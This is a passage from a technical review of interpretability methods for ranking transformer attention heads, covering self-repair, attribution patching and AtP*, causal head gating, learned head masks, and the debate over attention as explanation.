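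They conclude that sweeps remain useful for finding circuits. A few heads usually have far larger effects than the rest, so they will tend to stay near the top even when their scores are heavily reduced, although borderline heads may fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. They also report, without a systematic test, that induction heads and previous-token heads don't seem to be repaired. If so, Huang's copying task may be one of the safer tasks for single ablations.

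### Where it comes from

Some self-repair requires no response from any other component. Before computing the logits, the model divides the final residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer often writes in much the same direction as the rest of the stream. Removing it makes the stream shorter, and dividing by the smaller number S′ enlarges everything that remains. For a head that affects only the final stream, Rushing and Nanda derive

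change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51, or −0.31. The rescaling hides almost two-fifths of the head's direct effect. Another reason to avoid zero ablation is that, for one head of Pythia-160M, it shortened the residual stream on every token examined, whereas resample ablation did so on about 91 per cent.

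They estimate that rescaling offsets about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. This figure depends on limiting each token's value to between 0 and 100 per cent, because the raw values were too extreme to average. They present it as a rough indication.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) attributed at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation they checked to rescaling. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Ahmad and colleagues measured rescaling as a share of the compensation instead of as a share of the direct effect. They also swapped the signal in one or two MLP neurons for its opposite, which need not shorten the residual stream.

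Their main argument is that most compensating components don't switch on after damage. They were already working against the damaged component, and their opposition weakens when it has less to oppose. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish this from a true backup because it compares only two conditions. Ahmad and colleagues instead varied the signal gradually, on a task where four models from different families judged statements true or false. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it carries no information about the answer and −1 when it is fully reversed. A component that wakes up when the signal is lost should stay flat and then rise. A standing opponent should follow a straight line:

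contribution = own part + γλ, with γ below zero.

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, of which 52 were opponents and 16 passed the signal on. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the results at intermediate values reasonably well, with R² between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model.

Most of these components were MLP neurons. The closest test on whole heads used the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small. Seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were opponents. The other three did not clearly fit. The evidence outside GPT-2 comes from a single task, but if the result holds more widely, many "backup heads" resemble the anti-erasure example more than head B in the table.

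Opposition of this kind also seems to be common in ordinary runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers write to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer partly reversed the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. When they changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction. They found no such pattern in GPT-2 or Phi. Much of the research on backup heads used GPT-2 small, which may therefore be a poor guide to how newer models respond to a missing head.

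### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again to identify the indirect object. In each model, they zeroed enough name-retrieving heads to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits, then measured how much of that loss reached the output. Zeroing the same number of heads in each model would have made the comparison unfair, because the top heads contribute different amounts in different models. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

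| Pythia model | Contribution removed (logits) | Loss at the output (logits) | Share repaired |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 410M | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

Ablating the heads slightly improved the performance of the three smaller models, so a sweep based on total effects would have classified them as useless or harmful. In the three larger models, at least half of the loss reached the output. The change is closer to a step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters than to a steady decline.

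Gupta and colleagues trace much of the difference to heads that normally lower the logit of the right name, like GPT-2 small's negative name movers. These heads subtract about 1.1 logits in an ordinary run of the 410M model but only 0.2 in the 12B model, so the smaller model has more suppression to release when the name-retrieving heads are ablated. The 12B model still has backup heads, though. When the researchers held its most responsive heads at their normal output, the loss rose from 0.58 to 0.88 logits. Those responses came from 34 heads, compared with one in the 1B model.

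Single ablations may therefore be more trustworthy in larger models, at least for this task. Gupta and colleagues saw a similar trend in OPT, a family from Meta, but they tested no other behaviour. Evidence from GPT-2 suggests the opposite. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports mean ablation of the five strongest induction heads in several models, with the most extreme compensation in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, where the effects were just 4.7 and 3.6 per cent. The effects could also be small because larger models have more induction heads, so that five make up a smaller share of the total. McGrath and colleagues' figure of 70 per cent came from a 7-billion-parameter model, but it was for whole layers and a different task. The relation between size and self-repair is still unsettled outside Pythia and OPT.

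Training can change the amount of self-repair in a model of fixed size. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task increased the self-repair of head 9.9, a name mover. A score measured before fine-tuning may therefore not hold afterwards.

### Tests against a known answer

An alternative to these checks is to build a model in which the correct components are known. *InterpBench* (2024) is a collection of small transformers trained to follow specified algorithms. During training, researchers swap a component's activation between two inputs and reward the network if its output changes as the algorithm predicts. They also penalise any influence from components outside the intended circuit. They can then check whether a search method classifies each component or connection correctly.

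The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (2025) uses one such model and four naturally trained ones: GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gradient-based attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to mask did best on its circuit-finding test. Entrants in a shared task at the BlackboxNLP workshop later that year improved on these results by combining several methods and by regularising the search.

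Only the purpose-built model has a known correct circuit. For the other four, the benchmark scores a circuit by how well it reproduces the full model's behaviour at increasing circuit sizes. A method can score well by finding one sufficient set of components while missing a redundant set. The benchmark also ranks methods for finding whole circuits, including the connections between components, so the top-ranked method may not be the best at ranking single heads.

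Checks against known answers also validate only the operation tested. Quirke trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer to add and subtract, and used it to check a method for moving a computation from one prompt to another. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact internal state that the method could move. Quirke notes that this result doesn't validate the separate procedure that picked out heads in the large models.

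### Minimum checks for a claim about a head

A claim that a behaviour depends on a particular head should pass at least these checks:

1. A code test confirms that the intervention changes only that head's output, before the output matrix mixes it with the others.
2. The output measure is continuous, and the intact model's score on it leaves room for change in both directions.
3. The effect appears on prompts that played no part in choosing the head, and exceeds the effects of random heads from the same layer.
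4. The effect survives a second kind of replacement, such as a mean or a matched prompt in place of zero.
5. If the claim is that the head serves one task in particular, removing it does clearly less damage to other tasks that the model can do.
6. If the claim is that the head doesn't matter, its direct effect is also small, and removing it together with likely backups changes little.

A head can pass all six checks without anyone knowing what it computes. In Qwen2.5-7B's clock-time prompts, Quirke found that restoring the layer-0 head's normal output while the model read the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from removing the chosen five heads. The head might therefore have carried an instruction to add or subtract. To test this, Quirke copied the heads' state from an addition prompt into a matching subtraction prompt. The log probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209 nats,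 but it rose by 1.338 in a control that copied the state from a prompt that required the same computation as the target. The heads had carried over the general context of the prompt, but the experiment gave no evidence that they had carried the operation.

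## Gradient estimates and learned gates

A one-head sweep runs the model once for every head on every prompt, and the checks described above multiply the number of runs again. Gradients require less computation. After an ordinary run, or forward pass, a backward pass works back through the network from the output measure. For every number inside the model, it calculates how fast the measure would change if that number changed slightly. One backward pass covers all heads, and Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates that it takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

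Estimating zero ablation takes one forward and one backward pass. Estimating activation patching takes a second forward pass, on the other prompt, so the total compute is equivalent to about four forward passes, regardless of the number of heads.

| Model | Forward passes for a sweep | Equivalent for a gradient estimate | Saving | Saving at 100 separate positions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
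| GPT-2 small | 144 | 4 | 36× | 3,600× |
| GPT2-xl | 1,200 | 4 | 300× | 30,000× |
| Chinchilla 70B | 5,120 | 4 | 1,280× | 128,000× |

The last column is for patching each head separately at each position of a 100-token prompt. The GPT2-xl figure comes from Nanda, and the others use the same arithmetic. The computation saved by the gradient estimate hardly matters for whole heads in GPT-2 small, where Huang's sweep took 199 seconds. But with 1,000 prompt pairs on Chinchilla 70B, a sweep needs more than five million forward passes, while the gradient estimate needs the equivalent of 4,000.

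### Attribution patching

Let f(a) be the output measure when a head's output is a and everything after the head responds as usual. Replacing the clean output a with another value a′ changes the measure by f(a′) − f(a). Close to a, the measure changes at a nearly constant rate in each direction, and the gradient ∇f(a) lists those rates. Therefore

f(a′) − f(a) ≈ (a′ − a)·∇f(a).

This first-order estimate is called attribution patching. Suppose a head outputs two numbers, (0.5, −1.0) on the clean prompt and (0.3, 0.2) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (2.0, 0.5). The estimated effect of the patch is (−0.2 × 2.0) + (1.2 × 0.5) = 0.2.

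The gradient includes every route from the head to the output, so the result estimates the head's total effect. Setting a′ to zero gives −a·∇f(a), an estimate of the effect of zero ablation. Michel and colleagues used this kind of estimate to order heads for pruning.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patches on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were close for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention weights, and they recovered the broad outline of the known circuit. They were poor for the whole residual stream and for the first MLP, partly because the model rescales the residual stream before each layer uses it. Rescaling cancels any small change along the stream's own direction, so the gradient in that direction is zero. This matters much less for heads, because one head's output is a small part of the stream and usually points in a different direction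 from the rest.

Backup heads were an exception. The estimate gave them a large effect, while a real patch showed little because the model compensated fully. Nanda considers this partly an advantage, since the estimate draws attention to heads that a sweep would miss.

### Where the estimate fails

The formula is exact only if the measure changes in a straight line between the two values, and the softmax in an attention head is far from straight. If only one key changes, the attention weight w on its position depends on z, the difference between its score and a combined score for all other positions:

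w = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with slope w(1 − w).

When w is close to 0 or 1, the curve is almost flat, and the softmax is "saturated". The table compares the real change in w with the straight-line estimate for three invented patches.

| z before → after | w before → after | Real change | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 → −0.5 | 0.622 → 0.378 | −0.245 | −0.235 |
| 0 → 8 | 0.500 → 1.000 | +0.500 | +2.000 |
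| 6 → −2 | 0.998 → 0.119 | −0.878 | −0.020 |

When z falls from 6 to −2, the head stops attending to a position that had received almost all of its attention, but the estimate is about 44 times too small. When z rises from 0 to 8, the estimate is four times too large. Overestimates do less harm because researchers normally use attribution patching as a filter, then actually patch the highest-scoring components. This second step exposes components that were scored too high, but it doesn't test those the filter missed.

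A patch to a head's output comes after that head's own softmax, but its effect still passes through the softmaxes of later heads. The problem is more direct for patches to queries and keys, which researchers use to find out why a head attends where it does. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, compared real and estimated effects in Pythia-12B on a prompt that names Barcelona and asks for the country. The estimate ranked many important queries and keys far too low, including many whose patches changed the attention weights a great deal. Nanda's test on GPT-2 small had shown no such problem, so good agreement on one model and task is weak evidence about another.

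Gradient estimates can also miss a component whose direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as happens with self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.00 to the measure directly and subtracts 0.95 through later layers, for a total effect of 0.05. If the gradient overstates the subtraction by 5 per cent, the estimated total is 1.00 − 0.9975, or 0.0025, which is one twentieth of the true effect.

### AtP\* and missed components

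Kramár and colleagues repair both faults in a method they call AtP\*. For queries and keys, they calculate the new attention weights exactly and use the gradient only from that point on:

estimate = (patched attention weights − clean attention weights)·gradient with respect to the attention weights.

In the last row of the table, this would multiply the gradient by −0.878 instead of −0.020. Correcting all the heads together takes less compute than two forward passes. Reversed Attention instead ranks heads using the gradient with respect to the scores before the softmax.

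Their remedy for cancellation, GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each of the model's L layers, each time blocking the gradient through one layer's output. It then combines the results:

score = (1/(L − 1)) × the sum over layers of |estimate with that layer blocked|.

Suppose the head in the cancellation example belongs to a 48-layer model, and its whole indirect effect passes through one later layer. Blocking that layer leaves the direct effect of 1.00. Blocking the head's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other 46 gives 0.0025. These values add up to 1.115, and dividing by 47 gives a score of about 0.024. That is only half the true effect, but nearly ten times the original estimate.

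The extra backward passes add compute. If each counts as two forward passes, AtP\* takes the equivalent of about 30 forward passes in GPT-2 small, 102 in GPT2-xl and 166 in Chinchilla 70B. A sweep of whole heads takes about 5 times as much compute as AtP\* in GPT-2 small and about 30 times as much in Chinchilla 70B.

To compare methods, Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes each method needed to find and confirm the components with the largest real effects in Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. Attribution patching did better than patching components in random order, in blocks or in random subsets, and AtP\* improved on it further. The estimates were only somewhat less effective when the two prompts were unrelated pieces of text. On the Barcelona prompt, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction. GradDrop added less on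 sets of many prompts, because the cancellations differed from prompt to prompt and tended to average out. Kramár and colleagues therefore recommend AtP\* for a single pair of prompts and the softmax correction alone for attention components on many pairs.

These tests treated each head's query, key, value and output at each position as separate components, so they don't directly measure how well AtP\* ranks whole heads. They also assessed only the ranking, not the accuracy of the estimated effect sizes, and covered only one model family. Researchers have since compared attribution with patching in Llama-3.1-70B.

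Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging over prompt pairs. A head whose effect is +0.4 on half the pairs and −0.4 on the rest then scores 0.4 instead of zero. However, the score no longer distinguishes helpful heads from harmful ones.

AtP\* can still miss components, so they also devised a way to limit how important a missed one could be:

1. Set aside the components with the highest estimates, 1,024 of them in their demonstration.
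2. Patch many random subsets of the rest.
3. For each remaining component, subtract the average effect of the subsets without it from the average effect of the subsets that include it.
4. Use a t-test to find the smallest threshold that, at a chosen confidence level, exceeds the effect of every remaining component.

The difference in step 3 equals a component's own effect if effects add up. Otherwise, it differs from that effect by the component's total interaction with the others, multiplied by the probability of including each one. The two redundant heads from the earlier example have no effect separately and an effect of −2 together. If each subset includes a component with probability 0.1, step 3 gives head A a score of −0.2, so the error helps reveal the pair. An interaction that opposes a component's own effect would instead make the threshold too low.

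### One gate per head

A gradient estimates the effect of small changes around the model's normal state, one head at a time. Another approach trains a gate for every head and lets all the gates change together. Voita and colleagues did this to prune translation models, but they also kept training the model's weights. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) freezes the model and trains only the gates, one number per head.

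Gradient descent adjusts each gate G, between 0 (closed) and 1 (open), to make the target text more probable. The method needs no corrupted prompts or templates, so the text can be any set of prompts and answers, including long worked solutions to math problems. Fitting the gates takes minutes even for models with billions of parameters.

A gate that ends up near 1 is ambiguous, because the task may need the head or the head may make no difference. Nam and colleagues resolve this by fitting the gates without any added pressure and then continuing twice from that starting point. They minimise

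loss = −log P(target text) − λ × the sum of ln(G/(1 − G)) over all heads,

where they limit the second term so that it stays weak. A positive λ pushes gates open and gives a value G⁺ for each head. A negative λ pushes them closed and gives G⁻. A head that matters resists the pressure, while one that doesn't goes where the pressure sends it. The table shows the three scores for invented heads.

| Head | G⁺ | G⁻ | Facilitating: G⁻ | Interfering: 1 − G⁺ | Irrelevant: G⁺ × (1 − G⁻) |
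| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helps the task | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Harms the task | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.03 |
| Makes no difference | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.93 |

The irrelevance formula here comes from the paper's table. The paper's text swaps G⁺ and G⁻, which would give the head in the last row a score of almost zero.

The method also treats redundant heads differently than a sweep does. If either of two heads can do a job, the pressure to close gates can shut one but not both. The method then labels the open head facilitating and the other irrelevant, and a different random start may swap the labels.

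Nam and colleagues tested the scores by opening and closing individual gates while leaving the others at their G⁺ values. Closing facilitating heads lowered the log probability of the target text, closing irrelevant heads hardly changed it, and closing interfering heads raised it. These results confirm the scores in the setting where the gates were learned, but they don't show what each head does when all the others are fully on.

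They also compared gating with activation patching in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on six function-vector tasks, using each head's highest facilitation score from ten fits. Heads that stood out in patching had much higher facilitation scores than the rest. They consider patching less likely to select irrelevant heads and gating less likely to miss relevant ones.

A variant trains the gates to preserve one way of presenting a task while disrupting another. Gates trained on five tasks to preserve learning from examples and disrupt instruction following lowered accuracy on a sixth, forming plurals, from 98 to 92 per cent with examples and from 98 to 0 per cent with instructions. Gates trained to do the reverse lowered accuracy with examples to 0, but also lowered accuracy with instructions to 21 per cent. The heads behind the two abilities therefore overlap more in some tasks than in others.

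### Do head roles stay the same across Llama models?

The main experiments covered four Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, including two versions of the 3-billion model. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates with ten random seeds for each model on syntax, common-sense and mathematics tasks. Across 54 comparisons (three scores, three tasks and six pairs of models), the average correlation was 0.992 and the lowest was 0.949.

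These correlations most likely compare distributions of head scores. The paper describes them as correlations between "head scores", but it reports them alongside curves showing the share of heads below each score. Llama 3.2 1B has 512 heads and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024, so the heads can't be paired one to one, and the correlations can't show that corresponding heads have the same role.

Correlations between such curves are almost always high, because every curve rises from 0 to 1. Suppose the share of heads scoring below x is x in one model and x² in another. Half the heads in the first model and three-quarters in the second would score at least 0.5, yet the two curves would correlate at 0.97. The models could therefore differ considerably even with a minimum correlation of 0.949.

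The stability of individual roles is more informative. The table gives the percentage of heads that had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 in all ten seeds, then the percentage that did so in at least one seed.

| Task | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 1.2 / 72.1 | 1.5 / 67.9 | 0.7 / 72.8 | 1.4 / 68.5 |
| Common sense | 3.9 / 56.6 | 4.5 / 75.4 | 3.0 / 68.2 | 18.7 / 60.3 |
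| Mathematics | 38.3 / 81.1 | 24.6 / 75.1 | 18.3 / 74.4 | 25.3 / 75.0 |

Across all tasks, 84.0 per cent of heads were facilitating or interfering in at least one seed. Few kept the same role in every seed, except in mathematics, and no more than 1.3 per cent were interfering every time. Nam and colleagues conclude that a model contains several overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. The results fit that conclusion, but some of the variation may be noise in the fitting, since a head needs a high score in only one of ten seeds to count towards the 84.0 per cent. Either way, a list of heads from a single fit is unreliable.

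The table shows no consistent trend with size. The 8-billion-parameter model has by far the largest number of stable heads for common sense, while the 1-billion-parameter model has the most for mathematics. Even a clear trend could not be attributed to size alone, because the models also differ in training. Llama 3.2 1B learned partly from the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B.

### Choosing sets of heads

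The best single heads need not form the best set. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured how much the joint effect of two heads in GPT-2 small differed from the sum of their separate effects. Some pairs had noticeably more effect together than that sum, and others had less. Testing every set is impractical, since the model's 144 heads form about 770 trillion sets of ten. Greedy selection, which repeatedly adds the head that helps most, needs 1,395 tests per prompt to choose ten.

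Yan and colleagues instead give each component a mask m between 0 and 1 and mix its normal state with its state on an altered prompt:

mixed state = (1 − m) × normal state + m × altered state.

They applied the masks to attention weights, on sentences where a pronoun could refer to either of two people, and swapped "she" for "he" in the altered prompt. They used gradient descent to search for the masks that most change the model's gender bias, with a penalty of λ₁m + λ₂m(1 − m) per head that favours small sets and pushes each mask towards 0 or 1. They increased the penalty during training and stopped when few enough masks exceeded 0.5.

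They compared this with top-k selection, which chooses the heads with the largest individual effects, and with the best of 1,000 random sets. The table gives the results on the WinoBias dataset when each method could choose 10 per cent of the heads. A larger effect is better.

| Model | Random | Top-k | Learned masks | Minutes, top-k | Minutes, masks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 small | 0.080 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
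| GPT2-medium | 0.190 | 0.374 | 0.381 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| GPT2-large | 0.164 | 0.353 | 0.356 | 26.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT2-xl | 0.221 | 0.523 | 0.546 | 62.9 | 11.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.064 | 0.089 | 0.090 | 32.0 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.322 | 0.279 | 0.752 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

Top-k came close to the learned masks in every model except Llama-3.2-1B, where it did worse than the best random set. On another dataset, WinoGender, top-k beat the masks in that model by 0.450 to 0.366, so neither method is reliably better there. Greedy selection did slightly better than the masks wherever Yan and colleagues could run it, but with GPT2-medium on WinoGender it took 357 minutes, compared with 1.6 for the masks.

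Yan and colleagues conclude that top-k falls further behind the masks as models grow, but the evidence is mixed. Between GPT-2 small and GPT2-xl, the masks' advantage at 10 per cent of heads rose from about 1 to 4 per cent on WinoBias but fell from about 5 to 3 per cent on WinoGender. The saving in time grows much more clearly with model size. The sets of heads are also large, since 10 per cent of GPT2-xl is 120 heads.

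### When a shortlist is safe

Li and colleagues combine a quick ranking with a search for small sets of heads in controlled evidence aggregation, their experiment with symbol counts in Pythia-410M. For each of the 384 heads, they calculate how much its direct contribution to the logit difference between the two answers changes with the counts of the symbols B and C. They call this "attribution", though it needs no gradient and leaves out effects through later layers.

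They keep the 192 heads with the largest changes and reduce these to 48 by testing heads individually. A greedy search then builds sets of up to 12 heads, scoring each set on removal and recovery. Removal is the share of the count effect that disappears when they zero the set. Recovery measures how closely they can reproduce the effect by giving the heads their average outputs from prompts with the other count, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

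| Order of symbols | Count effect (logits) | Heads chosen | Removal | Recovery | Removal, random sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All B first | 0.239 | 1 | 90.6% | 0.974 | 2.0% |
| All C first | 1.965 | 12 | 65.5% | 0.759 | 4.3% |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 3 | 91.6% | 0.914 | 6.1% |
| Random | 3.184 | about 7 | 86.6% | 0.823 | 6.9% |

The random sets had the same number of heads in each layer. Li and colleagues also chose the same number of heads by their individual recovery scores. The greedy search beat this selection by 0.015 for the one-head set and by 0.129 to 0.169 for the larger sets, on a combined scale with a maximum of 2. Testing heads together therefore helped, though it required more runs.

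They derive a condition under which the shortlist is the one that unlimited data would give. Suppose there are n independent pairs of prompts and N heads, and ν limits how much a head's contribution varies from pair to pair. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured contribution is within

η = ν × √(2 ln(2N/δ)/n)

of its true average. If the last head on the list leads the next one by more than 2η, the shortlist is correct. With 384 heads, 100 pairs, ν = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the required lead is about 0.088 logits. With 5,120 heads it is only about 0.099, so the number of heads barely affects the bound. A larger model may still have more heads with scores close to the cut-off, and halving the required lead takes four times as many pairs.

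The guarantee covers only sampling error in the direct contributions. A head that works entirely through later heads, like the earlier head of an induction pair, can stay off the list no matter how many prompts the researchers use. Under a separate bound, if the contributions differ from the results of real interventions by at most ε, the combined removal and recovery score is off by at most ε divided by the count effect. An ε of 0.1 logits would allow an error of up to 0.42 when all the B symbols come first, but only 0.03 when the order is random. The theory doesn't give a value for ε, so researchers still have to run interventions to measure it.

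A set of heads that works well for one kind of prompt may also work poorly for another. When Li and colleagues transferred sets of eight heads between symbol orders, recovery ranged from 0.89 to −0.84. A negative score means the patch left a larger mismatch than no patch.

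## Rankings computed from attention maps

Unlike sweeps, gradient estimates and learned gates, attention maps take no computation beyond an ordinary run, because the model already computes one for every head each time it processes a prompt. They are also easy to read. Kadem and Zheng describe early studies that plotted the maps and found heads that seemed to link a verb to its object or a pronoun to a person. Since 2019, researchers have disputed that the tokens with the largest weights are behind the model's answer, and their experiments are also relevant to ranking heads.

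### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) mainly studies models built on a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. A single attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, from which the model makes its prediction. If attention explains the prediction, words with large weights should also matter by other measures, and moving the weights to other words should change the prediction.

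Jain and Wallace first ranked the words of each text by attention and by gradient, and compared the two orders using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With a BiLSTM encoder, the average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts. With a simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it was about 0.65 for both. They suspect that the BiLSTM causes the mismatch, since its vector for one word may contain information about all the others. A transformer's word vectors may also contain such information after the first layer.

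They then changed the weights and kept everything else fixed. In one negative review, the model attended strongly to "waste" and assigned a probability of 0.01 to a positive verdict. Concentrating the weights on "was" produced the same 0.01, and shuffling them at random changed the output by a median of only 0.006. For many other texts, a systematic search found very different weights that produced almost the same output. The clearest exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis. When the model predicted diabetes, changing the attention weights did change the output.

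Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, set chosen attention weights to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In classifiers that attend to the sentences of a document, zeroing the largest weight usually affected the output more than zeroing a random one. But in 84 to 90 per cent of documents, neither change altered the predicted class.

They also deleted attention weights in ranked order until the model's predicted class changed, which should take few deletions if the ranking is good. They compared ranking by attention weight with ranking by the gradient of the model's decision with respect to each weight. In every model whose encoder mixes information between words, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking did. Ranking by the product of gradient and weight often did slightly better than ranking by gradient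 alone.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights for each text separately, without showing that any trained model would produce them. An average film review in the dataset has 179 words, and with 179 weights to adjust and only one output to preserve, it is not surprising that some other combination works.

They therefore trained a second model, the adversary, to imitate the first model's predictions using different attention weights. This succeeded on all four datasets they tried, although the weights changed less than in Jain and Wallace's search. To test whether the new weights were as informative as the old ones, they gave both to a simple network that processes each word in isolation. The table shows the network's F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1.

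| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights helped the simple network on all four datasets, so they contain information about which words matter. The adversary's weights were much worse on three of the datasets. On the anaemia data they were just as good, partly because they had stayed closer to the original weights.

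Wiegreffe and Pinter also tested whether the models needed attention. On two news datasets, forcing the original model to weight all words equally lowered its F1 score by less than 0.01, so they dropped those datasets from the comparison. They distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its answer. They accept that their adversarial models should worry anyone who treats attention as the one faithful explanation.

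Later results are mixed. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) tried the same kind of adversarial training on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but it failed to produce different weights. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), however, describes a method that trains a model to put little weight on certain words while still relying on them.

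These results don't transfer directly to transformer heads. The 2019 debate mostly concerned models with a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith say they did not test multi-head attention. The debate was also about which words matter within one map, whereas ranking heads requires reducing each of hundreds of maps to a single number so that they can be compared.

### The forward attention norm

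The simplest such number is the size of the map. Katz and Wolf (2024), in *Reversed Attention*, include this forward attention norm as a baseline in their comparison of rankings, where it often did worse than a random order. With the usual definition of a norm, it is

‖A‖ = √(the sum of all squared entries of A).

Each row of the map adds up to 1. The squared weights in a row add up to 1 if all the weight is on one token, but only to 1/n if the head spreads its weight evenly over n tokens. For a 10-token prompt, the norm of the whole map therefore lies between about 1.71 and 3.16. The norm measures only how concentrated the attention is. It doesn't change if every large weight moves to a different token, if the value vectors are replaced, or if we ask about a different answer.

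High concentration is often a sign that a head is doing very little. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head has to put weight somewhere even when a prompt contains nothing relevant to it. Many heads then put most of their weight on the first token, which is called an attention sink. If that token's value vector is small, the head writes almost nothing. Katz and Wolf show a head in OPT-350m that attends only to the first token of "I like Italy and France. I visited the city of", and they suggest that heads do this by default when their function isn't active.

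The forward norm gives high ranks to heads that attend mainly to the first token. Averaging the maps over prompts before taking the norm, as Katz and Wolf describe in their appendix, favours these heads even more, because the first token is always in the same position. Averaging blurs the map of a head that reads from a different position in each prompt.

### Scores for a chosen pattern

A more selective approach is to decide in advance what a useful head's map should look like and score every head on how well it matches. For induction heads, *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* uses sequences of 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again, r′₁ to r′₅₀. The induction score adds up the attention from each token in the second copy to the token that came next in the first copy:

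induction score = the sum over i of a(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁).

The researchers divide this by the total attention to get a score between 0 and 1, then average the score over 1,000 sequences. A head that spread its attention evenly over all earlier tokens would score about 0.014, so even 0.2 is far above chance.

The score measures prefix matching but not copying, the other property in Olsson and colleagues' definition. The earlier head of the induction pair also scores close to zero.

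The retrieval score, by contrast, takes the model's output into account. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked a question that the sentence answers. While the model writes its answer, a head gets credit for a token if two conditions hold:

1. The model has just produced a token that occurs in the needle.
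2. The position with the head's largest attention weight is in the needle and contains that same token.

A head's score is the share of the needle's tokens for which it gets credit. Wu and colleagues averaged this score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and 10 positions for the needle. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1, which was true of about 3 to 6 per cent of heads. Between 45 and 73 per cent of heads scored exactly zero.

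An average of 0.3 can mean that a head copies some of every needle or all of a few, so Wu and colleagues also recorded how often each head copied at least one token. In a version of Llama-2-7B trained on long texts, 12 heads did so in every test. Others responded only to particular phrases, such as "eating a sandwich" or "in Dolores park".

Neither condition depends on what the head writes, so the score is still a correlation. Wu and colleagues tested it by disabling heads, and disabling the top 50 damaged retrieval much more than disabling 50 random ones. When a model invented an answer, the retrieval heads attended mostly to the first token, so a head can be an attention sink on one prompt and essential on another.

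The score counts only the largest weight, so a head that puts 0.5 on the first token and 0.4 on the right needle token gets no credit. The score also requires an exact copy. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that it may miss heads that find relevant passages by meaning, for instance when the model paraphrases. The paper also cites evidence that the selected heads generalise poorly to other domains. The original score is still used, for example in *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026).

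### Reversed Attention

Pattern scores work only for behaviours whose attention pattern researchers already know. Reversed Attention instead uses the loss to determine which parts of a map matter. Katz and Wolf obtain it from the backward pass, where it is an intermediate result in calculating the gradients of the queries and keys.

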